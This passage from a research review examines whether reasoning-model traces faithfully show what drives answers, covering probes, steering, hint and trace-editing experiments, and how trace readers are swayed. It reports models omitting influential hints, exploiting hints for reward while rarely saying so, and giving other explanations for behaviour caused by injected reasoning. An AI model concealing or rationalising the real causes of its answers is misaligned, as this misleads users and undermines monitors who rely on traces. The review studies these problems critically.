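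Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine models on seven benchmarks using the logit lens, which turns a layer's activations into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. They counted a model as committed when the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and its text as having reached the answer once the correct answer appeared anywhere in it. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the detected mismatches, the probability had hardly changed since the previous step. Li and colleagues call these steps "confabulated" and interpret them as text written after the model had settled on its answer.

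Their definitions allow another interpretation. Commitment is measured by the probability of the correct answer, so a model that has firmly settled on a wrong answer counts as uncommitted. A trace counts as having arrived at the correct answer even if it only lists it as an option. A step can therefore count as confabulated when the text already contains the correct answer but the model still gives it a probability near zero, which is the opposite of early commitment.

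This may be common. About 85% of the confabulated steps came from responses in which the model had not committed to an answer at least two steps before the text reached it. On MMLU-Pro, the text tended to reach the answer before the model committed to it. Li and colleagues take the 85% as evidence that confabulation is distinct from early commitment, but the figure also casts doubt on whether the models had already settled on an answer in most of these cases.

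Cutting a trace at a confabulated step gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step, so the text after a confabulated step is often unnecessary. This would be expected under either interpretation, because the text before the cut may already contain the answer.

### Decisions before the trace begins

Some choices are predictable before the model writes any reasoning. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, an earlier experiment on Gemma-2 9B, reported this for answers to questions. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model would call an external tool, such as a weather service, testing Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks.

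A linear probe on the activations just before the trace predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. Its predictions became less accurate about 5% of the way into the trace, then recovered. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) reports a similar dip in probes for an answer hinted at in the prompt.

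The probe's predictions before and after the reasoning agreed more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning may have changed the decision in up to a fifth of cases. The probe may also have recognised the type of request. For instance, some prompts offer no tools, which alone nearly determines what the model will do.

To test whether the early signal affects behaviour, Esakkiraja and colleagues took the average activations before tool calls and subtracted the average for cases without one. They added a multiple of this difference v to the model's activations h:

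$$v = \mu_{\text{tool}} - \mu_{\text{no tool}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. At the strongest settings, the push reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. A push based on an unrelated true-or-false distinction reversed no decisions, so the effect was specific to tool use.

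Because the researchers applied the push throughout the reasoning as well as before it, the experiment shows that this direction in the activations influences the choice, but not that the choice was fixed before the trace began. When they pushed Qwen3-4B towards using tools on one benchmark, 62% of decisions changed with thinking on and 29% with it off. If the trace had only justified a choice already made, thinking should have made little difference.

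The traces often contained invented reasons for the change. In one case, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Normally the model explains that it can't play music. When the researchers apply the push, it reasons its way to setting the volume to 100. The trace doesn't show that the researchers caused the decision.

The push could also lengthen deliberation without changing the outcome. When the researchers pushed Qwen3-4B away from tools on the same benchmark, its average trace grew from 208 to 477 tokens in the cases where it still called one. Some of these traces contained noticeably more hedging. The disturbance was artificial, but it shows that a model can express much more doubt and still take the same action.

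### Early answers that are still guesses

Calling reasoning performative implies that the model has already decided, but a probe shows only that the activations contain enough information to predict the answer. Suppose that halfway through each of 100 traces, a probe gives the model's current answer a 95% chance of being its final one. In 95 traces the answer stays the same, and in the other five the model finds a mistake and corrects it. The checking in the 95 would look performative, even though the same kind of checking caught the five mistakes. To show that a check is performative, researchers need evidence that the model would have kept its answer even if it had been wrong.

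A probe may even be detecting a word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. They read Qwen3.5-4B's activations just before it first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. One probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time. Another, trained to find the final answer from the same activations, was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

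That doesn't account for the early answers in R1's traces. Han and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on exam questions, using the same type of probe as Boppana and colleagues. The final answer was easier to predict than the next option the model would mention, and the probe did much better than its baseline even before the model had mentioned any option. On a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, however, their probe was right only 29.4% of the time a quarter of the way through the trace, against 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. A probe can fail even when a model has settled on its answer, and this one may have missed information that was there because it read only the latest 64 tokens.

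*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which a model counts as committed only once its forced answer is correct and remains correct at every later checkpoint. In that study, probes could read information about carried digits during the reasoning, but the forced answer usually became stably correct only near the end. So the information needed for an answer can be present before the model would give it. The test can't identify commitment to a wrong answer. It also requires the rest of the trace, so a developer couldn't use it to decide when to stop the reasoning.

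### Doubt on easy questions

Even with these limits, the MMLU results give good reason to discount some visible doubt. In about 41% of R1's traces, the probe could predict the final answer with high confidence throughout, yet roughly one step in 50 in those traces was still a turning point. Developers could train models to write fewer of these steps, but that might also change what the remaining doubts mean.

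Someone who relies on traces should therefore compare a response with the same model's usual responses to similar questions. Two reconsiderations might be normal when R1 recalls a historical term but unusual when it does simple arithmetic. Such habitual doubts may partly explain why hedges appeared in about 70% of the traces with correct answers in the SELFDOUBT tests.

Doubt in the trace can also be a useful warning after a model has settled on its answer. If a model has learned the wrong date for a battle, a probe may predict that date with near certainty from the first token. A "maybe" in the trace would still be a fair warning that the date could be wrong, even though the model is unlikely to change it. To find out how often this happens, researchers could take traces where the probe's confidence is high and compare the accuracy of those with and without turning points, on questions of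 similar difficulty.

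## Experiments that add hints or edit the trace

A probe can show when a model settles on an answer, but not what led to it. To find causes, researchers change one thing and compare the results. In a hint experiment, they ask a question with and without a clue such as "a professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, they check whether its trace mentions the clue. In a trace-editing experiment, they edit the reasoning text and see whether the answer changes.

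Both designs date from 2023. Turpin and colleagues put examples in the prompt that favoured a particular answer, and the models gave that answer but offered other reasons for it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe that result and also edit the trace itself, by cutting it short, rewording it, adding mistakes to it, or replacing it with dots.

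### A wrong hint and a fluent trace

These experiments matter to anyone deciding whether to trust a model's answer. Suppose a model is asked what a £50 coat costs after a shop cuts the price by 20%, then raises the new price by 20%. The correct answer is £48, but a stray note above the question reads "Answer: £50". The model writes that the cut and the rise cancel out, answers £50 and states 95% confidence. Its trace is short, with no hedges or abandoned attempts, so every signal a reader could count suggests that the answer can be trusted.

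If the note led the model to £50, the trace omits a cause of that answer. Asking the question again without the note would help to show whether it did. The trace also contains an invalid step, because the 20% rise applies to £40 and adds only £8. A reader can find that error without knowing about the note. If ten runs with the note all end in £50, the model is about as certain as the 95% it stated, even though its answer is wrong. If only five do, it is less certain than it stated.

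These faults can occur separately. A model that copied a correct hint could write a valid derivation without mentioning the hint, and a model that cited the hint could still include an invalid step, such as claiming that the percentages cancel out. Hint experiments measure omitted causes, and checking each step against the problem measures invalid steps. To find misreported certainty, researchers have to compare the certainty a model expresses with its token probabilities or its answers under repeated sampling, as Gani and colleagues did. Hint experiments don't make that comparison, so a model that rarely acknowledges hints doesn't necessarily overstate its certainty.

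### How often traces mention the hint

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known hint experiment in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the team added six types of hint to MMLU and GPQA questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. With outcome-based reinforcement learning, these rates rose modestly, then levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

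Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a reader who distrusts long traces might catch some of these omissions by accident. Young found no consistent link between trace length and acknowledgement of the hint, but compared the typical lengths of different models' traces, not traces from the same model.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open reasoning models, using 498 questions and hints that pointed to a wrong option. Young counted a case as influenced if the model changed its answer to the hinted option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the trace depended on the hint, a stricter test than whether the trace mentioned it. The table covers the five hints that added text, each with 5,976 runs.

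| Hint | Answers that changed to the hinted option | Traces that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key obtained without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |
| Answer that the automated grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Opinion of a Stanford professor | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's experiment. But Young's hints were more explicit, the judging criteria were different, and the model may have changed between the tests. The gap is therefore poor evidence that traces have become more faithful, and neither figure is a fixed property of DeepSeek-R1.

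Acknowledgement rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Young also used a looser check that passed any trace with a phrase such as "the professor believes" and sent the rest to a panel of three models. For the professor hint, the rate was 97.3% under this check and 53.9% under the stricter judge. So nearly all of these traces probably mentioned the professor, but many presented the answer as if they had reached it for other reasons. A bare mention may still be enough to warn a reader to check the answer.

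Some answers may also have changed by chance. Young ran each question once per condition, and models sometimes change their answers when an irrelevant part of the prompt changes. In the sixth condition, which only moved the hinted option to first place, 186 answers, about 3%, changed to that option. If chance changes were equally common with the other hints, they would account for more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the table's last row. A faithful trace would not mention a hint that had no effect, so the 35.5% may be too low.

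Traces mentioned the hints far more often than final answers did. A keyword search found a mention in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of answers, so someone who read only the answers would have missed most of these mentions. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that the models suppress this information, but the prompt told them to choose exactly one option, which gave them little reason to discuss a hint in the answer.

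*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also found that acknowledgement rates varied by type of hint, from 36.4% for hints that merely sounded confident to 71.8% for hints from an authority.

### Hints in retrieved material

A model that uses tools may find a hint in an email or a file instead of the user's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested both cases on 15 open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the prompt reveals the user's political leaning. The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The text either summarized the user's preference or gave raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

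Among answers that matched the user's preference, Gema and colleagues measured how often the trace stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user. For all 15 models, this rate was lower when the text came from a tool result rather than a user message, and lower when it was raw material rather than a summary. Averaged over summaries and raw material, the difference between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

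Some of the matching answers were probably coincidences. Each scenario has two opposing sides, and the researchers tested a user preference for each, so a model that ignored the preference and always took the same side would match it half the time. The models' answers matched 43% to 58% of the time, depending on the condition. The researchers removed some coincidences by excluding cases where the model already took a firm side without the added text. But a model that ignored the preference can't truthfully report following it, so the disclosure rates may understate how often models disclose real influence.

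Telling models to disclose their sources did not reliably fix the problem. A system prompt asked the models to say where each piece of information came from and how it shaped the answer. With this prompt, the difference in how often undisclosed tailoring occurred with tool results and with user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In the three Qwen 3.5 models, it narrowed mostly because undisclosed tailoring became more common with user messages. A developer who adds such an instruction would need to measure undisclosed tailoring in both cases before relying on the instruction.

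All the scenarios concern the user's preferences rather than questions with right answers, so the study can't show how often undisclosed hints cause errors. It does give a reason to be careful with systems that retrieve documents, because the trace would probably be less likely to mention the note in the coat example if the note were in a retrieved file.

### The dispute over unmentioned hints

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint experiments confuse unfaithful traces with incomplete ones. A model's computation involves so many interacting numbers that any readable account has to leave things out. In the coat example, the note might have led the model to the argument that the percentages cancel out, and the model might then have relied on that argument. The trace would describe the reasoning accurately but leave out the note that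 prompted it.

They first reproduced the usual finding. Across three small models, three sets of questions and three types of hint, at least 80% of the traces didn't mention the hint when it changed the answer. They then tested whether those traces affected the answers.

One test replaced the trace with three dots, and a trace passed if this changed the answer. More than 20% of traces passed in many settings, and up to 60% in one. Another test altered the model's weights to make it unlearn a single reasoning step. A trace passed if unlearning any one of its steps changed the answer the model gave without a trace. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces that could be tested passed. These results show that many traces influenced the answer, but such a trace can still hide why the model gave that answer.

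They also sampled many traces per question, to see whether a model that omits the hint once would mention it in another attempt. If c of n hint-driven traces mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen traces does so is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With the professor hint, this reached almost 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B at k = 16 but stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. It hardly rose with metadata hints and visual markers. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that models often leave out the hint only because a single trace is incomplete.

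The high figure doesn't require frequent mentions, because if each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be 89%. The different results for different hints don't settle the matter either, because a hint that models mention once in a thousand traces would give a nearly flat curve. At that 13% rate, a user who receives one trace still has only a 13% chance of seeing the hint mentioned.

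Causal mediation analysis is their most informative test. It separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the trace. Let x be the question and x_h the question with the hint. Let c and c_h be the traces the model wrote for each, and p the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over questions,

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

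Suppose the model in the coat example gives £50 a probability of 0.05 with its original trace and no note. Adding the note but keeping that trace raises the probability to 0.15, a direct effect of 0.10. Leaving out the note but inserting the argument that the percentages cancel out raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.80, an indirect effect of 0.75. Most of the note's influence would then pass through the text of the trace, although that text never mentions the note.

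With the professor hint, the indirect effect was statistically significant for all three small models on all three sets of questions. This is good evidence against the idea that the hint determines the answer and the trace has no effect on it. But it doesn't rule out rationalisation. A model that chose £50 because of the note and then invented an argument for it would also produce text that pushes a fresh run towards £50. In Qwen3-32B, a larger model tested with thinking on, the indirect effect of metadata hints was negative, so traces written after the model saw the hint pushed it away from the hinted answer.

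The judge that looked for mentions of the hint was also unreliable. Compared with the researchers' own labels, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. Zaman and Srivastava reran the dots and unlearning tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held. In the sampling test, the judge's mistakes also accumulate over many attempts. If it wrongly reported a mention in 5% of traces, it would wrongly report at least one in 56% of sets of 16 traces.

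The evidence supports Zaman and Srivastava's claim that omitting a hint doesn't by itself prove a trace unfaithful. Developers make the related argument that an incomplete trace can still help a monitor predict behaviour. But the distinction between unfaithful and incomplete traces helps little in judging confidence. Whether the trace in the coat example is unfaithful or only incomplete, it gives the reader no sign that the answer came from an unreliable note.

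### Edits to the reasoning text

Trace editing tests whether the answer depends on the text, including any doubts it contains. Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model whose traces averaged four sentences. They cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer, much as later researchers did with forced answering. The trace changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

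In one of the algebra problems, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The correct trace multiplies the two percentages to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model then calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. It followed the altered trace even though the question still gave the correct figure.

The contrast between tasks probably reflects how much the model needed the reasoning. It got 82 to 96% of the science questions right without a trace, but only 28% of the algebra problems. A smaller, 13-billion-parameter model also changed its answer after reasoning more often than the large one on seven of eight tasks. As models improve, more questions become easy for them, so results from one generation may not hold for the next.

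An unchanged answer after an added mistake is harder to interpret. Lanham and colleagues let the model write the rest of the trace after the mistake, so it may have ignored the text, or it may have read the mistake and corrected it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by deleting every step after the corrupted one, so the model can't correct the mistake in a later step.

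Lanham and colleagues also found that the model was no more accurate when its trace was replaced with dots than when it answered directly, so it didn't seem to do useful reasoning beyond what it wrote. Newer models can do such unwritten reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that meaningless filler raised accuracy in many frontier models, including by 10 points or more on both of the paper's tasks for Claude Opus 4.5. A trace without doubts is therefore weaker evidence of confidence on problems that a model can partly solve without writing anything down.

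### Injected reasoning

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, added sentences to traces. They wrote 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, each with one item that the model almost always included. They then started the model's reasoning with text in which it told itself to leave that item out. In an extreme version, the reason for leaving out Einstein was hatred for humans. In a plausible version, it was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. When the model left out the item, they asked it why.

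| Model | Fall in how often the item appeared: extreme reason | Fall: plausible reason | Disclosed the extreme reason | Disclosed the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3 points | 56.1 points | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.7 points | 92.7 points | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.8 points | 85.7 points | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Hao and colleagues summarise the fall as 73 to 92 points, but that range fits only the extreme reasons. Across both versions, the fall was 56 to 93 points. The injected text had a large effect, and when asked, the models usually gave other explanations, such as a wish to cover more fields of science.

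Unlike in hint experiments, the cause here was written plainly in the trace, but the model left it out of a later explanation. A user who wants to know what an answer is based on should therefore read the original reasoning, if it is available, and not rely only on the model's later explanation.

The experiment is weaker evidence of how naturally occurring doubts affect answers, because the injected text was a direct order, the requests had no single correct answer, and the researchers didn't measure confidence. Yoon and colleagues came closer to testing this when they removed the hedges from finished traces, which made the model more confident. A fuller test would add a specific doubt, such as "the second 20% may apply to a different amount", and check whether the model corrects its answer or only lowers its confidence.

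### Valid steps on unfamiliar problems

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, tested whether right answers come with valid steps, as a reader might expect if the trace affects the answer. They trained small models from scratch on iGSM, a synthetic set of school-style word problems. The software that generates each problem records which quantities each step should use, so a program can check the trace. The models were trained on problems with up to 15 operations and tested on problems with up to 23.

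A trace can be invalid even when its answer and all its arithmetic are correct. In one problem, two different quantities both equal 21, so a step that used the wrong one would still give the right number. The table shows how often correct answers came with invalid traces of any kind.

| Operations in the problem | Accuracy | Right answers with an invalid trace | Invalid traces that pass all syntax and arithmetic checks |
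|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (familiar) | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 (unfamiliar) | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78.1% |
| 23 (unfamiliar) | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51.2% |

The last column covers only invalid traces with right answers. At 23 operations, about half of these traces look sound unless the reader compares each step with the problem. The model had learned only from valid traces and had no incentive to hide anything, so concealment can't explain the errors.

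These figures give the share of right answers that have valid traces. Judging confidence requires knowing how likely an answer is to be right given its trace. At 23 operations, the model got 2,376 of 4,096 problems right, 1,626 of them with valid traces. The checker doesn't test which operation a step uses, so a few wrong answers may also have passed. If none did, accepting only answers with valid traces would give 100% accuracy at 40% coverage. About 30% of the rejected answers would be right, and validity would have an AUROC of 0.84, down from almost 1 at 15 operations. On unfamiliar problems, a valid trace would still be an excellent reason to trust the answer, but an invalid one would be a less clear sign of error.

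Even that depends on how the model learned to write traces. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces after scrambling the words of the opening sentences. With the lightest scrambling, the model got 98.5% of the 15-operation problems and 60.1% of the 23-operation problems right, about the same as the model trained on clean traces, but none of its traces passed the checker. Validity would have an AUROC of 0.5 for this model, because its right and wrong answers all come with invalid traces. With heavier scrambling, accuracy at 15 operations fell to 74.9%, still far above the 24.7% of a model that wrote no trace, so text can help a model reach the answer even if a reader couldn't follow it as an argument.

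These models have only 124 million parameters and were trained on only one kind of puzzle, so the percentages don't carry over to commercial systems. Puduppully and colleagues also say that their experiments don't measure faithfulness, since a model could compute the correct answer internally while writing invalid steps. In ordinary use, no program can determine which quantities each step should use, so a person or a second model has to check the steps against the question, and the result depends on how well that checker spots errors.

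## Tests of models and people who read traces

A fluent trace can lead a person or model to accept a wrong answer. Researchers measure this by showing some readers only the answer and others the answer with its trace. Weak models usually accepted more wrong answers when they saw the trace, while results for strong models were mixed. In the most similar test with people, those who saw the trace accepted more right answers but were no better at rejecting wrong ones.

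### Model judges with and without the trace

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had ten models judge answers to 500 questions from each of four datasets, two factual and two mathematical. Each judge saw the question and the answer, with or without the trace. It replied "certain" if sure the answer was correct, which counted as accepting it, and "uncertain" if not. The researchers classed GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 as strong judges and the other seven as weak.

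The table covers Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions, a factual dataset. Only 23.2% of them were right. The paper gives wrongly accepted answers as a share of all answers, so the table converts its figures into shares of the wrong answers and shares of the right answers. For a yes-or-no verdict, AUROC is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected.

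| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer only | Wrong answers accepted: with trace | Right answers accepted: answer only | Right answers accepted: with trace | AUROC: answer only | AUROC: with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 92% | 90% | 97% | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% | 57% | 75% | 85% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
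| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% | 0.81 | 0.74 |

All seven weak judges accepted more wrong answers when they saw the trace. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to identify the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video. Its trace puts the song on the wrong album, gives the name Amanda Kessel, and then confirms that name, although the right answer is Lisa Stelly. The rest of the trace is consistent with the mistake, so a judge that doesn't know the answer finds no sign of an error. Another trace contains more of a warning, because it dates Toyota's arrival in the United States to 1958 but includes 1957, the answer in the key, as a date given by some sources.

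Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can make some use of the reasoning. Claude's verdicts agreed with the answer key 75.8% of the time without the trace and 84.0% with it. But a judge that rejected everything would have agreed 76.8% of the time, because most of the answers were wrong. The trace mainly made Claude stricter. If a system used only the answers Claude accepted, the trace would raise its accuracy from 49% to 69% but cut the share of questions it answered from 43% to 19%. That could be useful where errors do serious harm, but it isn't clear evidence that Claude got better at telling right answers from wrong. Of the three strong judges, only DeepSeek-V3.1 had a higher AUROC with the trace, and the gain was small.

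Strong judges did far worse when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o accepted 17% of DeepSeek's wrong answers without the trace and 87% with it. Claude's acceptance rate rose from 12% to 63%. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's wrong traces were more plausible and better structured than Qwen's, though they didn't measure this. If they are right, a judge that handles one model's traces well may fail on a more capable model's traces.

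The effect was smaller in some runs. In a separate run on Natural Questions, the trace raised Qwen3-8B's acceptance of its own answers only from 53.7% to 61.7%, and its agreement with the answer key hardly changed.

In mathematics, a test set with few wrong answers can hide the problem. On GSM8K, seeing the trace raised Qwen3-8B's agreement with the answer key from 75.2% to 94.6%, but 94.0% of the answers were right, so accepting every answer would have scored almost as well. Tu and colleagues therefore also built a set of 140 MATH-500 answers, half of them wrong. On this set, Qwen3-8B accepted 53% of the wrong answers without the trace and 84% with it. The trace lowered agreement with the key for five of the six judges tested; GPT-4o's fell from 95.7% to 90.0%. The sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, improved from 52.9% to 63.6%.

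To find out what the judges were responding to, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, at the start of each trace, leaving the answers unchanged. Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0%, GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24.4% to 1.0%. Since 44.8% of the answers were right, DeepSeek-V3.1 was then rejecting nearly every right answer. Putting the statements at the end usually had a much smaller effect. Making them false lowered acceptance further for most judges, but adding more false statements didn't consistently lower it more. The statements had no bearing on whether an answer was right, though a judge may reasonably distrust a trace that includes irrelevant material.

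The judges had to give their verdicts without reasoning first. A judge that could work through the problem, or look up the name of the girl in the video, might be less swayed by a fluent trace. The experiment therefore shows the risk of asking a model to judge a trace without reasoning first, which is also the method that uses the least compute.

### Scoring the structure of the argument

A program can also score how a trace argues without judging whether its claims are true. Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, describe a metric of this kind. (The name is an acronym, and the metric is unrelated to the general term "trace".) A small classifier labels each sentence with its role in the argument. The roles include claim, evidence, warrant (the reason that connects evidence to a claim), qualifier (an expression of certainty or doubt), rebuttal and self-monitoring. The score is

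$$\text{TRACE} = 0.7\,V + 0.3\,C, \qquad C = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N_{\text{good}} - N_{\text{bad}}}{N_{\text{total}}} + 1\right).$$

V is the average match between each sentence's labels and a list of approved combinations. A plain claim scores 1, a hedged claim 0.5, and a remark such as "I need to be more careful" 0. C depends on sentence order. A move from a warrant to a claim counts as good, and a move from self-monitoring to a hedge counts as bad. Because hedges lower the score by design, the metric partly measures the same thing as a hedge count.

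The main result is a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy, based on 26,320 traces from seven models. But each data point is one model's average on one of 39 benchmarks, not a single answer, so differences in difficulty between benchmarks could explain much of the correlation, as they can with trace length. Kim and Yang also chose the good and bad transitions by trying many combinations and keeping the one that correlated best with accuracy, which would inflate the result.

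For individual answers, the differences are small. On a scale from 0 to 1, right answers scored an average of 0.071 higher than wrong ones in the natural sciences and 0.038 higher in business, economics and law. Structure seems to be more informative when an answer has to be derived than when it has to be remembered.

Kim and Yang reproduce a trace in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet argues well for a wrong answer. The question is how oxygen behaves as an oxidant in basic solutions and how fast it reacts in acidic ones. Claude correctly derives from two standard potentials that oxygen is a weaker oxidant in basic solutions. It then reasons that oxygen reacts faster in acid because acid supplies protons, which speed up the reaction. According to the answer key, oxygen reacts more slowly in acid. The trace scores 0.86. It includes a double-check, but Claude rechecks only the part it had right and repeats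 the faulty premise about protons. A program that counts checking phrases, as the hedge-to-verify ratio does, would also give the model credit for this double-check.

Kim and Yang give an example of a hesitant correct answer in which gpt-oss-20b diagnoses a young man who has been withdrawn for six weeks and believes he receives messages from aliens through his television. The model correctly chooses schizophreniform disorder, but its trace scores only 0.42. Kim and Yang attribute the answer to recall and call the reasoning structurally weak. That seems too harsh, because the trace gives the required duration of one to six months, rules out a brief reactive psychosis because there was no stressor, and rules out schizophrenia because six weeks is too short. Eliminating alternatives is a normal way to reach a diagnosis, but the metric gives no credit for a sentence that contains only a rebuttal.

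The metric did help in training. When Kim and Yang added it to rewards for accuracy and length, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 84.7% on GSM8K, compared with 77.9% without the metric. When they rewarded the metric alone, the traces shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence and no hedging. When they rewarded the metric and length but not accuracy, the model learned to write reasoning that was well structured but factually irrelevant.

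### People who see a trace

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a similar comparison with people. They gave high school graduates science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which were meant to be too hard for them to solve but not too hard to follow. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answer, and each of the others also saw one type of explanation, which was the full trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

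| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues write in their abstract that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures don't support this for full traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. The description fits the one-sided argument better, since that raised acceptance of both. People who saw the trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

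The groups were small, and the main text includes no significance tests. If all the judgements were independent, the rise in acceptance of right answers would be a little over twice its standard error, and the rise in correct judgements about 1.3 times its standard error. But each person made eight judgements, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The results are consistent with traces helping people somewhat or not at all.

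People judged the AI's answers less accurately when they found its trace helpful. When they rated the trace as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Only half of the answers were right, so accepting most of them was bound to cause errors.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice faults in the reasoning itself. The researchers showed each of 800 online workers one picture with a short moral scenario, a model's verdict, and a chain of reasoning. Some chains were sound, and in others the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction, or invented a detail. People reported an error in 69.0% of the chains with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail, 39.4% of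 those with a missing step, and 15.5% of the sound chains.

The result for missing steps matters because traces often leave out the hint that influenced an answer. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but has to work out independently that a step is missing. Six models also had difficulty, detecting between 30% and 68% of the missing steps. In one comparison, detection rose from 31% when the prompt asked a general question about errors to 79% when it listed the possible types of error, without more false alarms.

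People who missed an error in the chain rated their trust in the model at 3.12 out of 7, almost as high as the 3.23 for sound chains. Those who noticed the error rated their trust at 1.99. According to Palod and colleagues, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones.

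Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the chains. People reported errors in 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, but their trust hardly differed. These averages seem to include the sound chains, since the average for flawed chains alone was about 58%, so some of the extra reports in the hedged group may have been false alarms. Everyone saw a chain, so the study can't show whether seeing one made people better or worse at judging the verdicts. GPT-4V wrote the original chains to a prescribed format, and the researchers supplied the hedges, so the hedges didn't reflect the model's own doubt.

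### Well-placed and misplaced hedges

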